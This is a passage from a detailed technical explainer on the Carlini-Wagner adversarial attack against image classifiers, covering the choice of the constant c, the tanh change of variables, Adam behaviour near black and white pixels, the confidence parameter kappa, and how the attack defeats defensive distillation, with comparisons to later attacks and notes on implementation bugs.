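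In the linear case the threshold for $c$ is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the size of the gradient. Both vary from image to image, so no single $c$ suits a whole dataset. Rony and colleagues found that the best $c$ for individual MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed larger values.

Setting $c$ to a million works badly on a real network, although the example might suggest it, because the boundary is curved and the gradient changes direction along the way. When $c$ is very large, the first steps follow the steepest fall in the margin, almost ignoring the distortion, and may cross the boundary far from the point nearest the original image. The distortion term then pulls the image back, but only to the nearest local minimum. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also points to ill-conditioning,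 a common problem with penalty methods. With a large $c$, the total loss is very steep across the boundary and gentle along it, so an optimiser bounces from side to side and makes little progress towards the closest point.

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of $c$ on MNIST by running the attack with $f_6$ and values from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the larger values produced more distortion. They therefore use the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. This gave a distortion within 5% of the best over all values of $c$ for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. Even the best distortion is only an upper bound on the minimum needed to fool the network.

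Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, proved part of what the linear example suggests. They assumed the margin loss, a large enough $c$ and a piecewise linear network, and replaced Adam and the change of variables with projected gradient steps of shrinking size. Under these conditions the attack converges to a stationary point, which lies on the class boundary if the attack succeeds. It can't converge past the boundary because the penalty is zero there, and minimising the remaining distance term moves the image back towards the original. The theorem does not guarantee that the stationary point is the nearest point on the boundary.

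Rottmann and colleagues used this to detect attacked images. An image already on a boundary needs only a tiny change to switch labels again, so they attacked each incoming image and measured the distortion needed to change its label. In their best experiments, a randomly chosen attacked image needed less distortion than a randomly chosen clean one 99.73% of the time. They do not claim that the test is impossible to evade.

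### The algorithm

The full attack on one image and one target searches over $c$ and, for each value it tries, searches over the pixels. The settings below come from Carlini's program, except for the random starting points and the rounding, which come from the paper.

1. Set $c$ to 0.001. Set the lower limit for $c$ to 0 and the upper limit to $10^{10}$, which stands for "no success yet".
2. Start from the original image, or from a random point near it, and reset the optimiser.
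3. Compute the logits, the margin loss and the squared distortion. Take one step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel to its recent gradients. Repeat up to 10,000 times.
4. After every step, check the label. If it is the target and the distortion is the smallest so far in any round, save the image.
5. If any step in this round succeeded, lower the upper limit to $c$. If none did, raise the lower limit to $c$.
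6. Choose the next $c$. If no round has succeeded yet, multiply $c$ by 10. Otherwise take the midpoint between the limits.
7. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out. The program uses 9 rounds, and Carlini and Wagner used 20 when they compared the seven functions.
8. Round every pixel of the saved image to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If this spoils the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

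In the linear example, where the threshold is 2, the program would try $c$ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which all fail, and then 10, which succeeds. It would use the remaining four of its nine rounds to reduce $c$, trying the midpoints 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125, which succeed, and 1.5625, which fails. On a real network, the successful rounds end at different distortions, and the attack returns the image with the smallest distortion, whichever round it came from.

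The search ends at the decision boundary, where two logits are equal and the label could go either way. Adam's steps keep crossing this boundary in both directions, so the last image may be on the wrong side. Step 4 therefore saves the image closest to the original among those that landed on the far side during the search.

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was nearly ten times as fast. It came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps for 92% of attacks, so they ran most of the 10,000 steps only as a precaution.

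The attack uses random starts because a single descent can end in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner draw the starting points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the smallest distortion found so far. In the earlier version of the paper, this reduced the distortion by 12% on average. Carlini's program instead begins every round at the original image, so its attack is somewhat weaker than the one in the paper.

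Rounding matters because these changes are so small. Neighbouring pixel levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. The average distortion for a random target on ImageNet was 0.96. If it were spread evenly over the 268,203 values in an image, each value would change by 0.0019, just under half a level, and rounding would erase the whole change. Real changes are uneven, so some survive rounding and the repair step can build on them. The fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves each pixel by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely undoes its changes.

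### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. For ImageNet, they sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes as targets. The L2 attack succeeded every time. The table gives its average distortion next to DeepFool's.

| Dataset | DeepFool, any wrong label | L2 attack, easiest target | L2 attack, random target | L2 attack, hardest target |
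|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

DeepFool is untargeted, so it is fair to compare it with the L2 attack on the easiest target label. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack reached even the hardest label with less distortion than DeepFool needed to cause any misclassification. For a random target, the L2 attack's change per pixel value was about 0.06 on MNIST, 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet.

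The earlier version of the paper compares the attack with L-BFGS, the method it directly builds on, using slightly different networks and random targets. The new attack's average distortion was 1.51 on MNIST, compared with 3.24 for L-BFGS, and 0.31 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.13 for L-BFGS, which also failed on 17% of its CIFAR-10 targets. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own L-BFGS and DeepFool code for these tests, and the quality of a reimplementation can affect such figures.

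Rony and colleagues checked this comparison by rebuilding the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with the same architectures and training settings, taking the DeepFool code from a public library, and running both attacks untargeted. On MNIST the L2 attack again produced clearly smaller distortions, averaging 1.40 against DeepFool's 1.97, and DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-10 the gap almost closed, at 0.154 against 0.180. On ImageNet DeepFool had the smaller average, at 0.380 against 0.469. It failed on 1.5% of the images, but its advantage was even larger in the medians, which count failures as very large distortions, at 0.27 against 0.40.

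So the fivefold advantage on CIFAR-10 did not hold for a similar network with different DeepFool code. Part of the reversal on ImageNet may be because the attack ran as a single untargeted search, which Carlini and Wagner warn is often less accurate than their best case. Even so, the attack clearly did not find the smallest change on many ImageNet images. Its more dependable advantage was that it kept working when the network changed. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average change rose to 0.51 while the L2 attack's stayed at 0.13. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the averages were 4.96 for DeepFool and 2.08 for the L2 attack.

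Carlini and Wagner reported that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for the same distance metric, though they never took more than a few minutes per image. Rony and colleagues timed the nine-round version, with early stopping, on a single graphics card. It took about 0.9 seconds per image on MNIST, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 128 on ImageNet, or more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images. These times are practical for an attacker with one image to alter, but too long for a researcher who wants to train a network on fresh adversarial examples at every step.

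### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 and L-infinity distances don't suit gradient descent, so Carlini and Wagner approached each in stages. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result (the change multiplied by the gradient of $f$), permanently restores that pixel, and repeats the process on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. For random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better of two JSMA versions. It was also the first published L0 attack to produce chosen labels on ImageNet. For L-infinity, penalising only the largest change makes the search oscillate, because reducing one pixel's change makes another's the largest, and the first then grows back. The attack therefore penalises every change above a limit $\tau$, using $\sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau, 0)$, and lowers $\tau$ by 10% whenever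 all the changes are below it. This attack improved less on earlier work. For random targets on MNIST, the average largest change was 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the iterative gradient sign method, and on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets the older method was slightly better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner report that they could produce any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

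## The tanh change of variables

An ordinary gradient step can push a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1. In the linear example used for DeepFool, with weights 3 and 4 and a score of 1, the shortest move to the boundary changes the two pixels by −0.12 and −0.16. If the first pixel starts at 0.1, the move takes it to −0.02, which an image file cannot store. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel within the range. Adam does not enforce limits, so Carlini and Wagner needed another way to impose this box constraint.

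### Three ways to handle the box

The simplest remedy is projection, which sets every pixel below 0 to 0 and every pixel above 1 to 1 after each step. Carlini and Wagner warned that this can work poorly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the clipping changes the image without updating that information.

Momentum can keep a pixel stuck at black after the gradient reverses. An optimiser with momentum follows a running average of past gradients, and Adam normally keeps 90% of the old average at each step. Suppose the gradient has been pushing a black pixel darker for so long that the average has reached the gradient's full value, even though the pixel cannot get any darker. If the gradient then reverses with the same strength, the average after $k$ steps is $2 \times 0.9^k - 1$ times its old value, which changes sign only at the seventh step. The pixel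 therefore stays black for six steps, which is a short delay in a search of 10,000 steps.

Another remedy is to clip inside the objective, so that the optimiser works on unrestricted numbers and the network receives a clipped copy. This does not disrupt the optimiser, but it creates flat spots in the margin loss. If a number drifts to −0.02, the network receives 0, as it would at −0.03 or −0.01. The margin loss therefore gives that pixel no gradient, even if a lighter pixel would help the attack. The distortion term can still pull the number back towards its original value, but if the pixel was originally black, it pulls no further than 0.

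The L2 attack uses the third remedy, a change of variables. It writes each pixel as

$$x' = \frac{\tanh(w) + 1}{2}$$

and optimises $w$ instead of the pixel. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as its input runs from minus infinity to infinity, so $x'$ always lies between 0 and 1. The attack then minimises

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c\, f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

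with no constraint at all, and any optimiser will do. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping inside the objective that gets rid of the flat spots. The smoothing makes the flat regions less flat, but the slope near black and white is still tiny.

### The slope near black and white

The derivative of $\tanh(w)$ is $1 - \tanh^2(w)$. Since $\tanh(w) = 2x' - 1$, the slope of the pixel with respect to $w$ is

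$$\frac{dx'}{dw} = \frac{1 - (2x'-1)^2}{2} = 2x'(1-x')$$

The slope is greatest for mid-grey and falls to zero at black and white. The table covers the bright half of the range, and the dark half has the same slopes with negative $w$.

| Pixel value | $w$ | Slope | Slope squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.020 | 0.00039 |
| 0.9999995 | 7.25 | 0.000001 | $10^{-12}$ |
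| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

With plain gradient descent, the slope counts twice. Let $g$ be the derivative of the total loss with respect to the pixel, $s$ the slope and $\eta$ the learning rate. By the chain rule the derivative with respect to $w$ is $s\,g$, so one step changes $w$ by $-\eta\, s\, g$. The pixel then moves by about $s$ times that amount:

$$\Delta x' \approx -\eta\, s^2 g$$

If four pixels have the same $g$ and the learning rate moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.01 in one step, the same step moves a pixel at 0.9 by 0.0013, one at 0.99 by 0.000016, and one at 0.9999995 by $4 \times 10^{-14}$. The last pixel will not change visibly in any practical number of steps.

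The change of variables does not alter which image is best, because each value of $w$ corresponds to exactly one pixel value and the distortion is still measured on the pixels. But it adds places where the search can stall, because the derivative $s\,g$ is close to zero wherever $s$ is, even if $g$ is large and moving the pixel would help.

### Where the search starts

The attack starts from the original image, so it has to convert each pixel into its $w$. Inverting the formula gives

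$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

which is minus infinity for a black pixel and infinity for a white one. These pixels are common. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and photographs contain overexposed skies and deep shadows.

Implementations avoid the infinity by shrinking the image slightly towards mid-grey before converting it. *attack_cw.py*, an L-infinity version adapted from the attack library Foolbox, rescales the pixels to between −1 and 1 and multiplies them by 0.999999. Huawei (2019) uses the same factor in its MindArmour security library, as does *cw.py*, a PyTorch version of the L2 attack. A white pixel then starts at 0.9999995, with a $w$ of 7.25 and a slope of one millionth, as in the fourth row of the table.

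Carlini's program stores pixels as numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 and multiplies them by 1.999999, which puts white at 0.9999995 on the scale from −1 to 1. This gives a $w$ of 7.60 and a slope half as large. The paper mentions a slightly different fix, which replaces the factor ½ in the formula with ½ plus a tiny constant. As written, this helps only white pixels, because a black pixel still requires $\tanh(w) = -1$. It would work for both black and white if pixels were centred on zero, as they are in Carlini's program.

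Shrinking the image introduces no meaningful error. It shifts each pixel by at most 0.0000005, while neighbouring grey levels are 0.0039 apart. The programs also measure distortion from the shrunken image, so an unchanged image still has a distortion of zero.

The factor could safely be further from 1. A factor of 0.999 would start white pixels at a $w$ of 3.80 with a slope of 0.001, a thousand times steeper, and would shift them by only an eighth of a grey level. A factor much closer to 1 would do harm, because once $w$ passes about 9, $\tanh(w)$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the computed slope is zero.

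Random starting points do not solve the problem if a program generates them by randomising $w$. *cw.py* has an optional random start that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every $w$. This moves a mid-grey pixel by about 0.0005 and a white one by about a billionth.

### How Adam gets the pixels moving

Adam keeps two running averages for each $w$, one of its gradient, $m$, and one of its squared gradient, $v$. After correcting both for having started at zero, it takes the step

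$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady and much larger than $\epsilon$, the numerator and denominator have nearly the same size and cancel. The step is then about $\eta$ whether the gradient is 1 or 0.00001. This removes one of the two factors of $s$, so the pixel moves by about $\eta s$ per step instead of $\eta s^2 g$.

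At the usual learning rate of 0.01, a mid-grey pixel moves by about 0.005 per step, a little more than one grey level. A white pixel's $w$ has to fall from 7.25 to 2.77 before the pixel darkens by one level. At 0.01 per step that takes about 450 steps, and reaching a pixel value of 0.9 takes about 615. Adam can get there in roughly half as many because its steps become longer than 0.01. As the pixel leaves white, its slope and therefore its gradient grow by a few per cent per step, while $v$ averages over about a thousand steps and lags behind.

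A few hundred steps are a small part of the 10,000 the attack runs for each value of $c$, but they matter in shorter runs. After 100 steps at a rate of 0.01, a white pixel would still be within 0.00001 of white, and the attack would have changed only the greyer parts of the image. When Rony and colleagues limited the attack to 100 steps, they searched for the best rate between 0.01 and 1 instead of keeping the standard one. The notes in *cw.py* mention another PyTorch version with a rate of 0.0005. At that rate, even 1,000 steps would shift $w$ by less than one unit and leave black and white pixels where they were.

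The constant $\epsilon$ interferes when the gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$ itself. Suppose the margin loss has a gradient of size 2, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Each pixel's share is 0.071. For a white pixel, multiplying by the slope gives $7 \times 10^{-8}$, and multiplying by the trade-off constant $c$ gives the gradient that Adam sees. (The distortion term adds nothing at first, because its gradient is zero at the original image.) The first steps on $w$ would then be:

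| $c$ | Gradient on $w$ | Step with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.0007 |
| 0.001 | $7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.00007 |

At $c = 0.001$, where the search begins, a white pixel would need about 7,000 steps to change by one grey level. Most attacks need a larger $c$, so this slowdown usually matters little, but it gets worse as images get larger. If a gradient of the same total size is spread over the 268,203 values of an ImageNet picture, each value's share is 18 times smaller, and $\epsilon$ slows white pixels even at $c = 1$. The value of $\epsilon$ also varies between programs. *attack_cw.py* sets it to 10e-8, which is $10^{-7}$, ten times the usual value.

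This arithmetic is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's finding that plain gradient descent did as well as Adam, only more slowly. With the change of variables, plain gradient descent could hardly have moved any black or white pixel. They do not say how they enforced the box constraint in that test, or which images they used.

### Other pixel ranges

Many networks expect pixels on another scale. For a range from $a$ to $b$, the formula and its slope become

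$$x' = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}\tanh(w), \qquad \frac{dx'}{dw} = \frac{2(x'-a)(b-x')}{b-a}$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ these are the formulas above. Carlini's range from −0.5 to 0.5 gives $x' = \tanh(w)/2$, and a range from −1 to 1 gives $x' = \tanh(w)$.

*cw.py* uses limits of −1 and 1 by default because PyTorch programs usually subtract a mean from each image and divide by a standard deviation before passing it to the network. This gives a range of exactly −1 to 1 only if the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Other values give different limits, often for each colour channel, and using the wrong limits either excludes valid pixel values or allows invalid ones.

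The range also affects the measured distortion. Doubling its width doubles every distance, so a distortion of 1.4 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes 2.8 on the scale from −1 to 1. The squared distortion quadruples, which changes its size relative to the margin loss and hence the useful value of $c$. Carlini's range has the same width as the standard one, so his distances need no conversion.

### How much tanh contributes

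Carlini and Wagner tested each of their seven loss functions with all three ways of handling the box constraint, using Adam throughout. The table shows the results for the loss they chose, with which every attack succeeded. The distances shown are again probably squared.

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables (tanh) | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
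| Clipping after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

For random targets, the square roots are 1.86 for tanh, 1.85 for clipping after each step and 2.03 for clipping inside the objective. Tanh gives distances about 8% smaller than clipping inside the objective and within 1% of clipping after each step. Clipping after each step did not have the expected trouble with momentum, even though Adam uses momentum. It also gave slightly smaller averages than tanh for random targets with the other three losses that always succeeded. Tanh is convenient because it lets the attack use any optimiser unchanged, but it is not why the attack finds small distortions. Carlini and Wagner noted that the treatment of the box matters less once the loss is good.

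MNIST is a hard test for tanh because so many of its pixels start at the extremes of the allowed range. This may also explain why clipping inside the objective performed poorly. A black pixel is already at the edge of the box, so a single step in the wrong direction moves it to where the clipped function is flat.

With the weaker losses, tanh did worse than both forms of clipping. Using the loss $f_2$, which is based on the difference between probabilities, the attack reached random targets 44% of the time with tanh, 63% with clipping inside the objective and 74% with clipping after each step. The gradient of that loss is already tiny at the original image, and the tanh slope shrinks it further, probably to well below Adam's $\epsilon$ for many pixels.

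Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) made a second comparison in *EAD*. Their attack adds a penalty on the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels), but when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is zero, it minimises the same objective as the Carlini-Wagner attack. They minimised this objective on 1,000 MNIST images, first using tanh with Adam and then using a projected method with momentum and a shrinking step size. The average distortions were 1.377 with tanh and 1.369 with projection for the easiest target, 1.972 and 1.953 for a random one, and 2.639 and 2.510 for the hardest. Projection again did slightly better, with 5% less distortion on the hardest targets. The two runs also used different optimisers, so the gap may not come from how they handled the box.

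*ZOO* (2017) adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack for an attacker who can see a network's outputs but not its weights. It estimates each gradient by nudging one variable up and down by 0.0001 and comparing the losses. On MNIST, the estimated gradients vanished for pixels near 0 or 1, so the attack used clipping after each step instead of tanh.

With the numbers from Carlini's program, on which this attack was built, the slope is 0.0000005 and the two nudges produce pixel values that differ by $10^{-10}$. Near 0.5, 32-bit numbers are $3 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so both nudges usually yield the same image and the same loss. But on CIFAR-10, where most pixels are well inside the range, *ZOO* converged faster with tanh than with clipping.

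### Later attacks with and without tanh

Chen and colleagues wanted an L1 penalty to concentrate the changes in fewer pixels, but the penalty had almost no effect with tanh, so they gave up the change of variables. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 distance for random targets only from 22.46 to 22.27 with tanh, compared with a drop from 22.63 to 13.56 with their projected method. Other optimisers, including plain gradient descent, did no better with tanh.

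Their method follows each gradient step with a shrinkage step. If a pixel differs from its original value by $\beta$ or less, the attack restores it exactly. Otherwise it moves the pixel towards the original by $\beta$ and clips the result to the valid range. The L1 penalty's gradient has the same magnitude however small the change to a pixel is, so ordinary gradient steps tend to overshoot zero change and come back.

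The shrinkage step works directly on pixel values and has no simple equivalent for $w$. Chen and colleagues blame the failure on tanh being inefficient for penalties with sharp corners. But their comparison removes tanh and adds shrinkage at the same time, and ordinary gradient steps on clipped pixels, without shrinkage, might have failed too.

Other successors dropped tanh without criticising it. Rony and colleagues clip the pixels after each step of their attack, and their complaint about the Carlini-Wagner attack is its slow search for $c$. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* also enforces the box constraint with "a simple projection", and its optimiser combines momentum with a separate step size for each pixel. Carlini and Wagner expected clipping to cause trouble with complicated updates of this kind, yet the attack was competitive with the best of its time.

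*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) instead approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and finds the closest point on that surface that lies within the box of valid images. In the linear example at the start of this section, simple clipping would change the two pixels by −0.1 and −0.16, which would lower the score only to 0.06, just short of the boundary. The exact solution also sets the first pixel to 0, but changes the second by −0.175 to make up the difference. It reaches the boundary with a distortion of 0.202, compared with 0.200 if there were no box. If no valid image lies on the surface, the attack moves to the corner of the box closest to the surface.

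Some attacks kept tanh for the original reason. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) splits the search into simpler problems that it solves in turn, and uses tanh so that it can apply optimisers that have no built-in way to limit pixel values. *Daedalus* (2019), an attack on object detectors, uses tanh rather than the sigmoid or arctangent, which are also S-shaped, because tanh generally has larger gradients, which should make the search converge faster.

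For the sigmoid, this advantage amounts to a change of learning rate. The sigmoid is $1/(1+e^{-u})$, and

$$\frac{\tanh(w)+1}{2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2w}}$$

so the two curves are identical except that $u = 2w$. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, Adam would take the same path with the sigmoid at a rate of 0.02 as with tanh at 0.01. The arctangent really is worse near the edges. Scaled to the same range, its slope at a pixel value of 0.99 is 0.0003, compared with 0.020 for tanh.

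Tanh also suits fixed-budget attacks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) describes an attack that may change each pixel by no more than a fixed budget. It works out the lowest and highest change allowed for each pixel and uses tanh to cover just that interval, instead of clipping once for the budget and again for the valid range. With a budget of 0.03, a pixel at 0.01 may change by −0.01 to 0.03. The stated reason is again to avoid the flat spots that clipping can cause. A fixed-budget attack can also start every pixel in the middle of its interval, at $w = 0$, where the slope is steepest, instead of at the original image.

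## The confidence parameter and the second break of distillation

With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ at zero, the attack stops at the decision boundary, where the image is only just classified as the target and a slightly different network may well label it correctly. Carlini and Wagner used larger values of $\kappa$ to push images further past the boundary. This gave them a second way to break defensive distillation, without computing gradients on the distilled network. Larger values later also helped against detectors and MagNet.

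### What kappa does to the loss

The margin loss cannot fall below $-\kappa$. It decreases one-for-one as the target's lead over every other class grows, until that lead reaches $\kappa$. After that the loss is flat, and the distortion term pulls the image back toward the original. If the trade-off constant $c$ is large enough, the search settles where the lead equals $\kappa$.

Softmax turns a lead in logits into odds, because the ratio of two probabilities is

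$$\frac{F(x')_t}{F(x')_i} = e^{Z(x')_t - Z(x')_i}$$

A lead of $\kappa$ therefore means odds of $e^\kappa$ to 1 between the target and the runner-up: about 148 to 1 at $\kappa = 5$ and about $5 \times 10^8$ to 1 at $\kappa = 20$. The target's probability also depends on the remaining classes. In a ten-class network at $\kappa = 5$, it is 99.3% if the other eight classes have negligible probability and 94.3% if all nine non-target classes tie for second place. At $\kappa = 20$ it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so an image made at 20 and one made at 40 have the same reported probability.

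In the linear example used earlier to choose $c$, the margin starts at 4 and falls by 2 for every unit of distance $r$. The attack now minimises

$$r^2 + c\,\max(4 - 2r,\ -\kappa)$$

With $\kappa = 4$, the loss keeps falling until $r = 4$, so the smallest successful distortion and the smallest workable $c$ both rise from 2 to 4. If $c$ is 3, the search settles at $r = 3$, where the image has the target label but the target class leads by only 2. In general, the extra distortion is $\kappa$ divided by the size of the gradient.

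### Why kappa means different things on different networks

Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the labels and the boundary unchanged, but it shrinks the effect of kappa. In the linear example, the margin becomes 400 and the gradient 200, so a lead of 4 requires only 0.02 of extra distance.

| $\kappa$ | Odds against the runner-up | Distortion, original logits | Distortion, logits times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
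| 0 | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 4 | 2.02 |
| 20 | $5 \times 10^8$ to 1 | 12 | 2.10 |
| 40 | $2 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 | 22 | 2.20 |

No real network stays linear over distances like 12 or 22. The greatest possible distance between two MNIST images, one all black and the other all white, is 28.

Distillation at a temperature of 100 makes logits roughly 100 times larger. A kappa of 20 is therefore a large margin for an ordinary network but a very small one for a distilled network, so attacking both at the same kappa mostly compares their logit scales. Comparing distortion avoids this problem because distortion is measured on the pixels. A transfer experiment in which one ordinary network produces all the images also avoids it, because kappa then has the same scale throughout.

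### How programs decide that an attack has succeeded

When kappa is above zero, an image can be classified as the target without the requested lead. Carlini's program counts that as a failure. At every step it subtracts kappa from the target's logit and checks that the target still has the highest score. For an untargeted attack, it adds kappa to the correct class's logit and checks that another class still scores higher. In the linear example with $\kappa = 4$ and $c = 3$, every step would fail this test, so the program would raise $c$. If no step in any round passes, it returns an array of zeros, which on its pixel scale is a plain grey image.

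The PyTorch library torchattacks includes kappa in the loss but not in the success test. It counts any image with the target label as a success and keeps the one with the least distortion. In the linear example with $\kappa = 4$ and $c = 4$, the search moves from 0 to 4, and the program saves the first image past 2 because every later one is further from the original. Raising kappa therefore hardly changes the returned image. A researcher who tested transfer with this code could see the same low transfer rate at every kappa and wrongly conclude that the defence stops high-confidence examples.

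The library also computes the margin incorrectly when the target's logit is negative. It picks out that logit by setting all the others to zero and taking the maximum, which gives zero if the logit is negative. For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and −1, where the target is ship with logit −1, the code computes a margin of 2 instead of 3, and the gradient does nothing to raise the score for ship. Pixels that are exactly black or white start at an infinite $w$ and never change, which is a serious handicap on MNIST. The library doesn't search for $c$ either, because of the time it would take, according to the documentation.

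### The direct attack on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner first attacked distilled networks with kappa at zero. They trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at $T = 100$, the defence's most effective temperature, and the L2 attack reached every target on every image. The margin loss bypasses the softmax, so the inflated logits did not stop the attack. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* also reports complete success at every temperature tried, with 4,500 attacks per dataset.

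The average distortions from Carlini and Wagner's experiment were:

| Target label | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". The attack's success rate did not fall at all, so this is fair as a judgement of whether the network withstands the attack, but it is too strong for the distances on CIFAR-10, which nearly doubled. They also wrote that their L-infinity attack did about equally well on distilled networks, yet its average distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.013 to 0.023. In the earlier version of the paper, where they tested only MNIST, they reported a rise in L2 distortion from 1.51 to 1.84 and granted that distillation had added "at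 least some security".

Even the larger CIFAR-10 changes are tiny. A distortion of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, shifts each value by 0.011, or just under three grey levels, compared with about one and a half for the ordinary network. Part of the rise could also come from the search working less well on inflated logits, and testing a single pair of networks is not enough to establish how much of the rise would remain after retraining.

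To test the effect of temperature, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The average distortion from the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so a higher temperature did not move the adversarial examples further from the original images.

Chen and colleagues later repeated the temperature test on MNIST with eleven distilled networks. The average distortion for random targets was 1.94 at $T = 1$, 2.18 at $T = 10$, 1.96 at $T = 70$ and 2.30 at $T = 100$. Across all eleven, the correlation with temperature is about 0.46, which could easily be chance with so few networks. The network trained at $T = 70$ was no harder to attack than their undistilled network, which had an average distortion of 1.97. Differences between training runs could therefore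 account for much of the 25% rise that Carlini and Wagner saw on MNIST. Those differences would have to be far larger on CIFAR-10 to explain the 82% rise there, and Carlini and Wagner's temperature test did not cover that dataset.

### Transfer onto a distilled network

The second break relies on transfer, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on an ordinary network and feeds them to the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner argued that any robust defence must prevent transfer. They expected examples to transfer more often if the ordinary network misclassified them with higher confidence, and they used the parameter kappa to control that confidence.

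The linear example shows why this should help. Suppose a second network's boundary lies in the same direction but at a distance of 3 instead of 2. An image made on the first network with $\kappa = 0$ stops at 2 and fails on the second, while $\kappa = 2$ takes it to 3. Now suppose the second boundary is also 2 away, but in a direction 60 degrees from the first. Each unit of movement brings the image only half a unit closer to that boundary, so it has to travel 4 units, which requires $\kappa = 4$. A larger $\kappa$ makes up for both kinds of mismatch as long as the directions to the two boundaries are roughly similar.

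For a baseline, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained an ordinary network on each half. They generated adversarial examples against one network, with $\kappa$ ranging from 0 to 40, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate climbed steadily until $\kappa$ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. They then repeated the experiment with defensive distillation on the second network, and the transfer rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

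Distillation did make transfer harder, but doubling kappa does not necessarily double the distance. The image has to reach the first network's boundary before kappa adds any distance, and the amount it adds depends on the gradient beyond the boundary. Carlini and Wagner reported transfer rates for this experiment but not the distortions. The distortions matter because a change large enough to turn a 3 into a recognisable 8 would also count as a successful transfer.

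The test works even if a defence blocks gradients completely, because the attack differentiates only the ordinary network. The defended network is only given the finished images to label, and vanishing gradients do not help it label them correctly. If many examples transfer while direct attacks fail, gradient masking is the likely explanation. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended that anyone proposing a defence run a strong attack on it directly and also show that high-confidence examples from an unprotected model do not transfer.

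### Why the transfer rate peaks, and what a failure means

Two later groups repeated the test on MNIST with a network distilled at $T = 100$, and neither reached a 100% success rate with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues found that its success rate for random targets peaked at 87.4% near $\kappa = 40$ and then declined. Its best rate for the hardest targets was 30.5%. Their own attack, which adds an L1 penalty, reached 98.6% for random targets and 87% for the hardest. They counted an example as a success only if the distilled network gave it the chosen label. Carlini and Wagner also tracked untargeted transfer, which is easier because any wrong label counts, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

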